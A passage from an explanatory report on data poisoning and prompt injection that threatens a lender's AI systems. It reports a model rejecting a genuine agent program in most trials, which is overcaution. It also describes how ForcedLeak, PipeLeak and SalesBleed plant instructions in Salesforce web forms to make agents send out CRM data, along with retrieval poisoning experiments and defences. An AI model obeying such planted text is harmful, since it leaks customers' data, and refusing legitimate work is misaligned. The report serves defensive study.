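Fifty invented loans lower the estimate only to 9.5%, while 1,000 lower it to 5%. If the lender had started with 10,000 real loans, including 1,000 defaults, the same 1,000 invented loans would lower it only to 9.1%. Adding real data dilutes this attack, but it did not weaken the gibberish backdoor.

Real scoring models are more complicated than an average, but experiments have shown similar weaknesses. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues poisoned linear regression models, which predict a number from a weighted sum of input fields. One of their datasets consisted of loans, for which the model predicted the interest rate. The attacker could add records making up as much as 20% of the data and choose both the inputs and the outcome in each. Prediction errors rose considerably. It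 is quite ordinary for one broker to send a lender a fifth of its applications, although almost nobody could control 20% of a web crawl.

It is a strong assumption that an attacker can choose the outcome, since the imaginary lender records repayments itself. The assumption becomes realistic if the broker also collects the instalments and reports them. Fraud detection often has this weakness, because a bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when a merchant or another bank reports it.

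A backdoor in a scoring model might again need only a few records. If hardly any genuine applicants ask for exactly £61,370, a small number of invented loans for that amount could train a flexible model to predict that such loans are always repaid, since few real records would contradict them. The model's overall accuracy would barely change. The attack may fail on some types of model, which are designed to ignore patterns found in only a handful of records.

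### Has anyone poisoned a real model?

The Australian warning mentioned earlier, that hostile actors are already poisoning AI training data, comes from advice that ASD's ACSC reissued in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to this advice, joint reporting has "confirmed" the poisoning, and other research from 2025 found that several organisations had been victims.

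The first claim rests on one document. In the New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the page that makes the claim links only to the joint guidance of May 2025. In that guidance, the NSA and its partners describe poisoning as something malicious actors do and call attacks on web data "viable threats", but they name no attacker, victim or affected model. For web data, they cite 2023 research by Carlini and colleagues, who showed that such attacks were possible but found no sign that anyone had carried one out. The agencies may have classified evidence, but what they published does not justify the word "confirmed".

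The second claim has weakened over time. The original version, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), said "around 25%" of organisations had been victims of data poisoning. The agencies changed this to "several organisations" in March 2026 without explaining why, and neither version names the research. The proportion would be hard to measure even with a well-run survey, because a company rarely has a way of knowing that someone poisoned its data, and respondents may mean quite different things by "poisoning".

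Microsoft examined 60 days of email traffic and found 50 attempts by 31 companies to influence AI assistants, according to ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*. The companies used links that offered an AI summary but contained hidden instructions for the assistant to remember a brand as trustworthy. Microsoft calls this "AI recommendation poisoning". The attempts targeted the assistant's stored memory and did not alter any training data.

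Some older cases have better evidence. The security company Nisos lists attacks on Gmail's spam filter and on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day of its launch in 2016, after users had taught it to post abuse. Both systems learned from what their users sent them, so attackers could feed them misleading data directly. These cases show that people will mislead a learning system when they can, but neither involved a dataset the developer had obtained from a supplier.

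People are trying to influence newer models, as Poison Fountain and the Pravda network show. There is still no evidence that a commercial model learned from their material and behaves differently as a result.

The closest thing to such evidence concerns DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. Some security researchers credit a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator with planting text in public code repositories that later allowed users to bypass the model's safety rules. If they are right, this was a demonstration rather than a hostile attack, but it shows that the method works on a widely used system. However, DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot check whether the model learned the behaviour from that text.

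Even a developer with full access to the data could find it hard to prove an attack. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop something like a backdoor by accident, by learning a misleading shortcut from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a weakness without having planted it. To prove poisoning, an investigator would have to find the altered records and show that the model behaves normally when trained without them.

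## What happens when an AI system reads scraped feeds live?

When an AI system looks up pages while answering a question, a false page can change the answer even if the model was never trained on it. To poison a model through its training data, an attacker has to place many documents, wait for a developer to collect them and hope that later training doesn't undo their effect. With retrieval, a single page may be enough, and it can work as soon as a search engine lists it.

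### From question to answer

Retrieval begins with a query. When a loan officer asks the lender's assistant whether a joinery firm has won any large contracts, the software either searches using the question as written or turns it into several shorter searches.

The next step is the search. An assistant that uses the web sends its queries to a search engine. One that uses a company's own documents often compares meanings instead. A program called an encoder turns each stored text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The question gets a list too, and the software calculates a score for every text. A common method is to multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results:

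*score = (q₁ × t₁) + (q₂ × t₂) + … + (qₙ × tₙ)*

The q values belong to the question and the t values to the text. If each list had only two numbers, a question with values 3 and 1 would score 7 against a text with values 2 and 1, but only 5 against a text with values 1 and 2.

The software then ranks the texts by score and gives the top few to the language model, which writes an answer from them. The score measures how closely a text matches the question, but not whether it is true. An attacker therefore needs a text that ranks high enough to reach the model and is convincing enough to change its answer.

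### Five texts among 2.7 million

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this attack in *PoisonedRAG*. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved texts.) They chose 100 factual questions from each of three public datasets and had a language model invent a wrong answer to each. For each question, they added five short texts to the collection that the system searched, all supporting the wrong answer. The simulated attacker could not see the collection, the encoder or the model that wrote the answers.

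The main collection held 2,681,468 texts, mostly ordinary passages from Wikipedia. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. On two larger collections, the figures were 99% and 91%.

The size of the collection gave little protection because the model received only the five highest-ranked texts. On average, 4.8 of those five were the attacker's.

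The planted texts ranked well partly because each repeated the wording of the question, which a real attacker would have to guess. But when the researchers planted only the false statements, without the question's wording, 69% of answers on the main collection still changed to the attacker's version. They also tested two defences, rewording the question before the search and looking for unnatural text, and found both insufficient. *PoisonedRAG* used five texts per question, but *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a successful laboratory attack with only one.

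### One page on the live web

In these experiments, the researchers put the texts directly into the collection. On the web, an attacker first has to get a page into a search engine's results. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, using real web pages and the commercial assistants ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro.

The researchers invented 56 harmless claims and published one page about each. Most of the claims concerned data voids, subjects on which hardly any reliable information exists. One page, for example, explained "algorithmic sanctuary zones", a term they had made up. After 25 days, they asked each assistant about each claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 answers.

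The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers. Seven of these answers only listed a link to the page, while 149 used its content. In 109 answers, or about 22% of the total, the assistants repeated an invented claim without warning the user.

The choice of website mattered most. Pages on a site more than six years old appeared in 56% of answers. Pages on new, free sites appeared in 29% if the researchers had submitted them to Google by hand, and never appeared otherwise. Submitting a page is easy, so the 29% is probably the most worrying figure. A sceptical tone made warnings more common but had no clear effect on whether the page appeared.

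Every question contained the invented term or claim, so the experiment does not show how often a user would come across such a page by chance. Guerra and colleagues assume that someone has already led the user to look up the subject.

The lender's own software searches for a firm by name, and most small joinery firms have hardly any news coverage. If someone published a fake article about a large new contract on a site that the feed scrapes, it might be the only article the assistant found.

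### When genuine pages compete

A false page is less likely to succeed on a subject that many others have written about. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They saved real search results, replaced the first result or the first three with their own pages, and checked whether the model recommended the attacker's product or service. Their figures therefore apply to attackers whose pages are already at the top of the results, whereas Guerra and colleagues had to get their own pages there.

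The average success rate was 13.4%, but it varied by model and type of manipulation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's choice, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4% of cases.

| What the attacker changed | Average success rate | Highest rate for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Search summary that did not match the page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
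| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three apparently independent sources that agreed | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three sources that cited one another | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Hidden instructions in these web pages almost never worked, but that is weak evidence about instructions hidden in customer records, which an assistant may have more reason to trust. Ordinary-looking false evidence worked much better. It succeeded more often when it came from more sources, but repeating the same source didn't help, and a page's exact position in the results made little difference. One page may be enough on a subject with little existing coverage (a "data void"), but on a well-covered subject an attacker gains a lot by appearing to be several people.

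When the three sources cited one another, 15% of the answers that did not recommend the attacker's choice still moved noticeably towards it, according to the language model used to judge them.

### When a defence refuses to answer

Chen and colleagues also told three of the models to examine sources critically, compare them and look for hidden instructions. This lowered the success rate but did not bring it to zero.

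A low success rate can also be misleading, because researchers usually calculate it like this:

*attack success rate = answers that match the attacker's target ÷ questions attacked*

An assistant that refuses to answer 95 out of 100 questions and gives the attacker's answer to one has an attack success rate of only 1%, but it is useless. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out that many defences decline to answer when the evidence is doubtful, and that none of the papers it reviews reports how often this happens. Some of those papers report overall accuracy, which indirectly reflects refusals. An attacker who only wants to stop people from getting an answer succeeds whenever the assistant refuses.

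Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in a smaller test of whether the models would install add-ons for AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the safest model in the main test, rejected OpenClaw, a genuine agent program, in eight out of ten cases without an attack. By contrast, GPT-5.4-mini, which had been almost as safe in the main test, and GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated add-ons in 17 out of 18 cases when several sources appeared to support them.

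Small changes to genuine documents can also be hard to catch. The construction paper cites research in which a checking program reliably blocked injected instructions but had difficulty detecting a swapped name or value. For a lender, an example would be a changed turnover figure in an otherwise genuine set of accounts.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

DFRLab measured the Pravda network's growth in the Common Crawl archive, and the network also appears in live search results. It republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers on about 150 sites and writes nothing original, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a new language model, cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

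The articles attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect that the network publishes them for machines to read. They call this "LLM grooming", the mass publication of false claims so that language models repeat them. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researchers who coined the term refer only to a "potential intent".

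NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had been finding the network's claims in chatbots' answers since August 2024, according to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database. In NewsGuard's best-known audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten chatbots on false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time.

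Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) published a reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, with a much lower figure.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | Based on 15 false stories that the network had spread | 13: five from NewsGuard, five on obscure claims from the network, three on widely debunked claims |
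| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% (21 of 416) |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12% (56 of 450) | 8% (34 of 416) |

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its rules for classifying answers. They also say it used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and included in its 33% figure some answers in which the chatbot had described the claim as disinformation. If they are right about those answers, the figure is too high. Their own questions included three about well-known falsehoods, which chatbots handle more easily, so part of the difference between the two results comes from the choice of questions.

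The chatbots also varied widely around the 8% average. Almost all the links to the network came from Microsoft's Copilot, which gave 104 of the 416 answers, so roughly three in ten of its answers must have contained one. Most of these answers treated the claim cautiously. Across all the chatbots, only four answers used a link to the network to support a false claim, but about a third of the other answers with such links presented the network's sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

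The disagreement about the cause is more important. Of the 34 answers with links, 14 came from NewsGuard's questions and 20 from the researchers' own questions about obscure claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, the links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. They conclude that chatbots link to the network when they find little else on a subject, and that the main remedy is more reliable reporting.

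The evidence for data voids is good, but it does not rule out manipulation. Anyone who publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids, and may intend to. Guerra and colleagues later showed that an attacker can invent a subject and then publish the only page about it. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes both accidental exposure and deliberate grooming. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create a data void on purpose, although their subtitle says the links reflect "information gaps, not manipulation".

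Their argument is stronger against the idea that the network has changed the models themselves. A model that had learned the network's claims in training would probably repeat them without needing a link. Developers can also filter training data, as the makers of TildeOpen did by excluding the network's sites, but filtering does not affect what a chatbot finds when it searches the web.

Data voids can also close. In an informal test published by the Australian university UTS (2025), ChatGPT and Copilot were asked two of NewsGuard's questions again, and both called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers. The author describes the test as anecdotal, but the result is what one would expect once journalists have written about a false story.

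### How a Reddit joke reached DuckDuckGo

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users a false claim that President Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. This was a real attack on a public service, unlike the experiments above, though it was apparently a joke. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* links it to r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members post false stories to mislead AI systems.

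According to the posts, Trump died on 7 June after Vance bit him. A website called WKNA 49 also published the story. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers above the search results, then repeated it, citing WKNA 49 and an unrelated ABC News report. The ABC News link made the answer look better supported than it was. The Western Journal's *DuckDuckGo's AI Assistant Claims Trump and Vance Have Died from Rabies*, citing the technology site Futurism, calls WKNA 49 satirical.

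One user had asked, "When did Trump die of rabies?" Few reliable pages contain those words, because journalists rarely report on deaths that did not happen. A question about Trump's health would have returned thousands of genuine articles, but this one led to a data void that the group had created.

The false answer probably came from web pages that Search Assist read live. DuckDuckGo says the tool scans the web for relevant content, writes an answer from it and links to one or two sources. Some accounts, including the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), instead describe the incident as a case of poisoned training data, which is probably wrong. Live reading also explains why the false answer appeared less than three weeks after the invented date of death, whereas the supporters of Poison Fountain have to wait for someone to train a new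 model.

DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked" and corrected the answer. An operator can fix a retrieval error quickly by blocking a page, without retraining the model. The source of the story is still online, however. A Reddit spokesperson said in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) that the company had taken no action against r/poisonai because the group is "clearly satire". Most people would agree, since one post gave Vance's age as 205, but Search Assist evidently treated the satire as fact.

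It is unclear how many people believed the answer. Mediafax's *Un program cu Inteligență Artificială a anunțat că Donald Trump*, a Romanian news report, says that many users believed it and mourned the two men. That claim may be based on the group's own posts, since pretending to mourn was part of the hoax.

### The false Associated Press tweet

A person who reads a strange answer can check it before acting, but automated trading programs may act on a headline within seconds. Some were doing so long before current language models existed.

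On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 1% within a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly once the agency and the White House denied the story. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility.

Observers at the time blamed much of the speed of the price drop on programs that scanned news and social media for words such as "explosion", although human traders also sold and nobody can say precisely how much each contributed. The tweet came from the agency's genuine account, so a program that checked only the sender would have accepted it. Checking a second source would have exposed the error within minutes, but a trading firm that waits for one may lose money on every true story that its competitors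 act on first. The denial brought prices back up, but it did not reverse the sales already made.

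## How can a partner's CRM carry an attack?

A CRM collects text from people outside the company, so a stranger can put words into it without breaking in. If the company shares its records with partners, those words also reach the partners' AI assistants. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers repeatedly used public web forms to take control of assistants that read the submissions. In the same years, criminals stole customer data from many companies' CRMs through connected software.

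### How strangers write to a CRM

Salesforce, one of the largest CRM suppliers, has a feature called Web-to-Lead, which turns a completed web form into a lead, the record of a possible customer. The people who fill in these forms include conference attendees and the targets of marketing campaigns, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. Outside content can also enter a CRM through emails that software converts into support cases, posts by outside users, uploaded files and data from partners' systems, according to Latent Breach (2026), a pseudonymous security blogger. A sales team may also import a trade fair's attendee list, in which each visitor has typed their own details.

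Such forms are easy to find. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a preview of an August 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that searching Google turned up hundreds of forms that create support cases.

Once a stranger's text is in a CRM, copying can hide where it came from. In the imaginary broker's CRM, the joinery director's comment is in a field labelled "applicant's message". The lender's database has no such field, so the synchronisation job puts the comment in a general "notes" field, below the note by the broker's employee. The database lists the job's account as the author because that account created the copy. If the lender already has a record for the firm, a clean-up program may merge the two and keep the newer values. When the assistant reads the notes, they look like one text from an approved partner, and it cannot tell which sentences a member of the public wrote.

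### ForcedLeak

In September 2025, Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, published an attack called ForcedLeak. It worked on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, at companies that used Web-to-Lead forms. The flaw it exploited scored 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale.

The security news site The Hacker News (2025) describes how the attack works. The attacker fills in the form and writes instructions for the agent in the description field, which Salesforce stores with the rest of the lead. Later, an employee makes an ordinary request for the agent to process the lead, and the agent carries out both the request and the hidden instructions. It searches the CRM for information about other leads and sends what it finds to the attacker's server in an image request. In Noma's demonstration, according to SecurityWeek, the image request contained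 email addresses from the CRM.

Salesforce had a list of trusted outside domains, but one had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. Split-view poisoning exploits the same weakness in image datasets.

Noma reported the problem to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. Salesforce took back the domain and released patches that stop agents from sending output to web addresses not on the trusted list. ForcedLeak was a demonstration by researchers, and neither news site reports that anyone used it against a real company.

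### Why closing the exit is not enough

Salesforce told customers that the trusted list would help stop data from escaping "after a successful prompt injection", so an attacker may still be able to give the agent instructions despite the patch.

The underlying problem is that a language model receives the developer's rules, the employee's request and the stranger's text as one sequence of tokens. Developers can put markers around the stranger's text and train the model to treat anything between them as data. This helps, but the model has only learned to respond to the markers in a certain way, and an attacker may find wording that gets a different response. Noma blamed ForcedLeak on the model's inability to tell data from instructions. Researchers at Capsule Security, another company that sells protection for agents, reached the same conclusion in 2026, according to an article from the security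 magazine CSO Online reposted on longform.social.

Two later demonstrations on Agentforce started with the same kind of form but used different exits.

| Demonstration | Entry | How the data left | Salesforce's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak (Noma, September 2025) | Public lead form | Image request to an expired trusted domain | Took back the domain and enforced the trusted list |
| PipeLeak (Capsule, April 2026) | Public lead form | Email | Patched the flaw and stressed human approval |
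| SalesBleed (Zenity, September 2026) | Public lead form | Domain name lookup | Fixed the gap in the trusted-list control |

Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that in PipeLeak, the agent sent lead data out by email. A list of trusted web addresses does little to stop that. SalesBleed got around the list through the domain name system, the internet's directory, which a program uses to find a website before contacting it. The name being looked up can contain data, which the attacker can read even if the program never opens the website. Zenity reported the flaw in June 2026 and Salesforce fixed it on 18 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*.

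The security companies that found all three flaws have an interest in making such flaws look serious. Capsule published PipeLeak as it launched publicly with $7 million in funding, according to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026). But Salesforce changed its product each time, so the flaws were evidently real.

It is harder to say how often such an attack would succeed, because a demonstration has to work only once and researchers can try many wordings beforehand. These cases therefore don't contradict the very low success rate that Chen and colleagues measured for instructions hidden in web pages.

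### When the assistant can change records

A stranger's text can also make an assistant alter a CRM. At Black Hat in 2025, the security company Zenity demonstrated this on Einstein, another Salesforce assistant. The researchers used a public form to plant instructions in support cases. When a sales representative asked Einstein about open cases, it replaced the email address of every contact in the CRM with one the researchers had chosen. A real attacker could have read the company's emails to its customers and forwarded them so that neither side noticed.

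The attack worked only if the company had enabled an extra action for the assistant. Salesforce said it had fixed the flaw on 11 July 2025, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*.

Altered records are worse for partners than stolen ones, because synchronisation copies the changes into the partners' own systems. If an attacker put their own addresses in applicants' records in a broker's CRM, a lender that synchronises with it nightly would receive the false addresses in an unusually large but otherwise normal update. The lender might then send the attacker loan offers containing the applicants' financial details.

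### Defences

An agent is most exposed when it can read sensitive data, receives text from outsiders and can communicate with the outside world. Capsule calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", according to TechTarget. Removing any one of the three makes data theft much harder, but each also helps make the agent useful.

Marking where text came from is a sensible start. The lender could keep the director's comment in its own field, with a label that is copied wherever the comment goes. Only showing the label to the model would do little, but ordinary software can enforce a rule based on it. For example, the software could switch off email and web links whenever the assistant reads text that an outsider wrote.

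This would affect almost every loan application, since applicants write part of each one. The lender might therefore need two assistants, one that summarises applications but cannot act, and another that can send emails but receives only numbers and fixed categories. Passing the first assistant's summaries to the second would remove the protection, because a summary can repeat an attacker's instructions.

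Limiting what the assistant can look up reduces the damage an attack can do. In SalesBleed, the researchers used their text to request company names and deal sizes, but they could have requested anything the agent's search tool could reach. An assistant that summarises one application needs access to that application and perhaps the firm's earlier ones, but not to the whole customer database.

Such limits can fail if agents can delegate work. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes a test on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to handle support requests. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni put an instruction in a support ticket. The agent that read the ticket had a simple job, such as sorting tickets, but it called on other agents that could read customer records and send emails. ServiceNow replied that the system was working "as designed", but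 it updated its documentation and warned customers. When AdExchanger published its article, the feature that let agents call on each other was still on by default.

Restricting outbound links is useful even though SalesBleed got around one such control. Salesforce's newer assistant, Agentforce Coworker, removes web addresses from its output unless an administrator has marked them as trusted, according to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*. Someone then has to check regularly that no trusted domain has changed owners since the administrator added it. Domain name lookups and email need separate controls.

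Requiring approval works best for actions that are rare and easy to judge. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* show that in August 2025 the company began requiring confirmation before its standard agents updated a contact, and later that month before they reset a password or cancelled an order. An employee who asked about open cases would probably be surprised by a request to approve a change to a contact's email address. But these confirmations would not have stopped ForcedLeak, because the agent only had to look up records and produce an answer. After PipeLeak, Salesforce also made confirmation the default for emails that agents send, according to Claw Times.

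Approval also takes time. If an agent asks for confirmation 400 times a day and an employee needs 30 seconds to check each request properly, the checks take three hours and 20 minutes. After approving hundreds of harmless requests, the employee may not read the next one very carefully. Costello thinks human approval is the only way to fix the ServiceNow problem, but he accepts that it would undercut the automation customers are paying for. He suggests that agents should at least not be able to call on one another until a customer turns the feature on.

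Companies can also use a detector, a separate model that looks for injected instructions. Salesforce has built one that gives each text a probability score. The company using it has to choose a threshold, and a strict one will flag some honest customers. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of 10,000 enquiries a month, staff would have 100 innocent messages to check. A determined attacker can also keep trying:

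*chance that at least one attempt gets through = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ*

If a detector misses 1% of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. This assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success and that nobody responds to the attempts the detector catches, though a competent security team should.

Someone also has to act on the warning in time. Capsule published PipeLeak alongside ShareLeak, a similar attack on Microsoft's Copilot Studio through a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. longform.social reports that Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious, but the data still got out. Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

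Patches and new controls don't remove old records, so text that someone planted before a patch may still be in the CRM, where an agent could read it. The Hacker News therefore relays advice to search existing leads for unusual instructions. A company that receives copies from partners would have to search those as well.

### False leads and scoring models

False records can also do harm without containing any instructions. Many companies use a scoring model to predict which leads will become customers, so sales staff can call the most promising first. Anyone who can submit a lead can add an example to that model's training data.

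An attacker who uses false leads to lower a score does not have to fake the outcome. An invented customer never buys anything, so the company itself will label the record "no sale", which is the label the attacker wants. Distorting a loan model is harder for an applicant because the lender records who repaid.

Suppose 200 joinery firms contacted the lender last quarter and 40 of them took out a loan. A competitor now sends in 300 enquiries from joinery firms that do not exist:

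*estimated conversion rate = loans made ÷ (real enquiries + false enquiries)*

The estimate falls from 20% to 8%, so the model moves joinery firms down the list. Staff call them later, and some borrow elsewhere in the meantime. If the delay halves the number of loans to 20, the true rate falls to 10%. The competitor can then stop the attack, because the lender's genuine data now supports the low score.

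Raising a score is much easier if the model predicts an early sign of interest, such as opening an email or clicking on a link, than if it predicts completed loans. A simple program can open emails and click on links, but somebody would have to take out a loan.

A simple precaution against the first attack is for staff to mark a lead as "not genuine" instead of "no sale" when its telephone number doesn't work, so that the lender can leave it out of the training data. An attacker would then need working numbers and people to answer them. The lender should also check whether an unusual number of enquiries came from one broker or one form, which it can do only if the records still show where each enquiry came from.

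The case for this danger rests on reasoning and laboratory work. In the loan experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker had more control over the records than someone submitting false leads would have. None of the incidents in this section involved a scoring model. Companies that pay for each lead do receive invented ones, but the supplier usually wants the payment and affects the buyer's model only by accident. The buyer may attribute that effect to a bad quarter.

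### Salesloft Drift and Gainsight

The attacks described so far used forms open to anyone, but attackers can also use connections that customers have approved. In August 2025, thieves got into the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies through Drift, a website chat tool owned by Salesloft. They used stolen OAuth tokens, which let one program use another without a password. Each token belonged to an approved connection, so the thieves' requests appeared to come from Drift.

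Salesforce disabled the connection to Drift by 27 August and to all other Salesloft products by the next day. It said in its advisories that the incident did not stem from a vulnerability in its core platform. That is a fair point, but customers' data still left through a connection that the platform was designed to allow.

A similar incident followed in November 2025. Salesforce noticed unusual activity involving apps from Gainsight, whose software helps companies keep their customers, and revoked the apps' access. Another incident, in June 2026, involved Klue, a market intelligence company. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that the intruder reached data in Salesforce and other sales platforms, and that the security companies Huntress and Tanium were among those affected.

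According to its own announcement, Salesforce began enforcing stronger security settings for its customers in the same month, including multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. This protects employees' accounts, but a stolen token would still work because the program it was issued to has already been approved.

The Drift and Gainsight incidents are known as data thefts, but for an AI system that uses the data, it matters more whether the thieves could also have changed records. An OAuth token gives its holder whatever permissions the customer granted the connected program, and these vary by customer. A reporting program needs only read access, but Drift passed details from website chats to the CRM, so at least some of its connections presumably could create or update records. It is unclear whether the stolen tokens allowed this or whether anyone tried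 it.

In a separate campaign in 2025, criminals tricked administrators into installing a fake version of Data Loader, a Salesforce program for handling records in bulk. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* describes the fake as able to extract, update and delete data. The criminals could therefore have altered records, but they used the program for theft, which is easier to turn into money through extortion.

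A company affected by such a breach can find out more about its own case than is in the public reports. Its administrators can look up which permissions the connected program had. If it could write to the CRM, they can compare the current records with a backup from before the breach. Someone will have to review the differences, because they will include the program's legitimate updates under the same account name. The company's partners should check their copies too, but they can start only once the company tells them about the breach.

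## How far can public records be trusted?

The official status of an entry in a government register usually shows only that someone filed a document. It may not show who filed the document, and it is weak evidence that the contents are true. A register seems safer than a partner's CRM because a public body keeps it and can often punish people who file false information.

A register that only records filings checks that each form is complete and then publishes it. Verifying an entry requires comparing it with something outside the form, such as a passport or a bank statement. The same register might check a director's passport but publish the company's turnover exactly as the director typed it. Software that copies the record receives the name and the turnover in the same format, with no sign that the register checked only the name.

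### Identity checks at Companies House

Before Companies House checked identities, people registered directors under names such as Donald Duck, according to *Kalle Anka i styrelsen* (2026), a report from the Swedish business site Realtid. In March 2024, the banking trade association UK Finance warned banks about "rogue filings", according to Biometric Update's *Companies House takes new measures to fraud fight but not biometric IDV*. Companies House gained new powers the same month. It has since changed more than 140,000 company addresses to a default address to prevent misuse, its chief executive, King (2026), writes in *Becoming the trusted guardian of corporate transparency*.

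Identity checks became compulsory for new directors on 18 November 2025, and existing directors had up to a year to comply. People can verify themselves through a free government login or an authorised agent (Companies House, 2025).

A year later, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). About one in six appointments on the register was still unverified. The checks also led to more than 75,000 corrections to personal data, which gives some idea of how many ordinary errors the register had contained.

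The checks help establish who a director is, but they do not cover the accounts. They also don't stop a front man from lending his name to someone else. Companies House says verification makes impersonation much more difficult, "but not impossible". People who file documents on a company's behalf don't yet have to verify their identity. The government has postponed that requirement until November 2027 at the earliest, according to Mondaq's *Company Law* (2026).

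A missed identity check doesn't necessarily affect what is on the register either. In September 2026, courts convicted three directors in the first prosecutions under the new rules. One of them had signed and delivered her company's accounts while unverified, according to Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* (2026). Gateley Legal's *Directors Prosecuted For Failing To Verify Their Identity* (2026) explains that failing to verify does not generally invalidate a director's actions.

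Some of the directors who have not verified their identity may not exist. The software company Shareflo found 56,710 companies whose annual confirmation statement was between one and twelve months late on 1 September 2026, 139% more than a year earlier. By 19 September, some had filed and others had directors who had verified themselves for another company, leaving 33,675. Shareflo suspects that some of their directors cannot pass the check because they are not who they claim to be. This evidence is indirect, as Realtid points out, because an honest director can also miss a deadline.

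### A flaw in the filing service

While Companies House was introducing these checks, its online filing service had a flaw that let one company's representative interfere with another company's record. An October 2025 update introduced the flaw, and Companies House closed the service when it learned of the problem on 13 March 2026. According to Neidle (2026), in *Companies House flaw exposed five million directors and enabled company hijacking*, any of the five million registered companies could have been a target.

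A flaw in Companies House's WebFiling service let logged-in users see other companies' private details and may have let them file accounts or a change of director for those companies. In his first statement, *Update on Companies House WebFiling security issue*, King (2026) said there were no reports of anyone having done so. Companies House later reported in *WebFiling issue information and updates* (2026) that the investigation had found "a very small number" of cases of unauthorised access or attempted changes. Companies House believes these cases are connected and has no evidence that others used the flaw.

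Nobody could have altered documents already on the register, but this would not have protected a lender, because its software normally retrieves a company's latest accounts, which would have been the false ones.

### Hoax takeover bids on EDGAR

False filings can also move share prices. EDGAR is the system through which the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), receives and publishes company documents. On 14 May 2015, a filing on EDGAR announced a false offer to buy the cosmetics company Avon, and Avon's shares rose by 20%. The SEC (2015) alleged that a Bulgarian trader gained about $5,000 by selling contracts tied to Avon's share price. It had two accounts containing about $2 million frozen.

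The SEC's *PTG Capital Partners, Ltd* (2020) describes the supposed buyer as a fictitious entity. Two trading companies agreed to pay $1 million in penalties without admitting or denying the allegations. A court ordered the trader, who had not defended the case, to pay $470,000.

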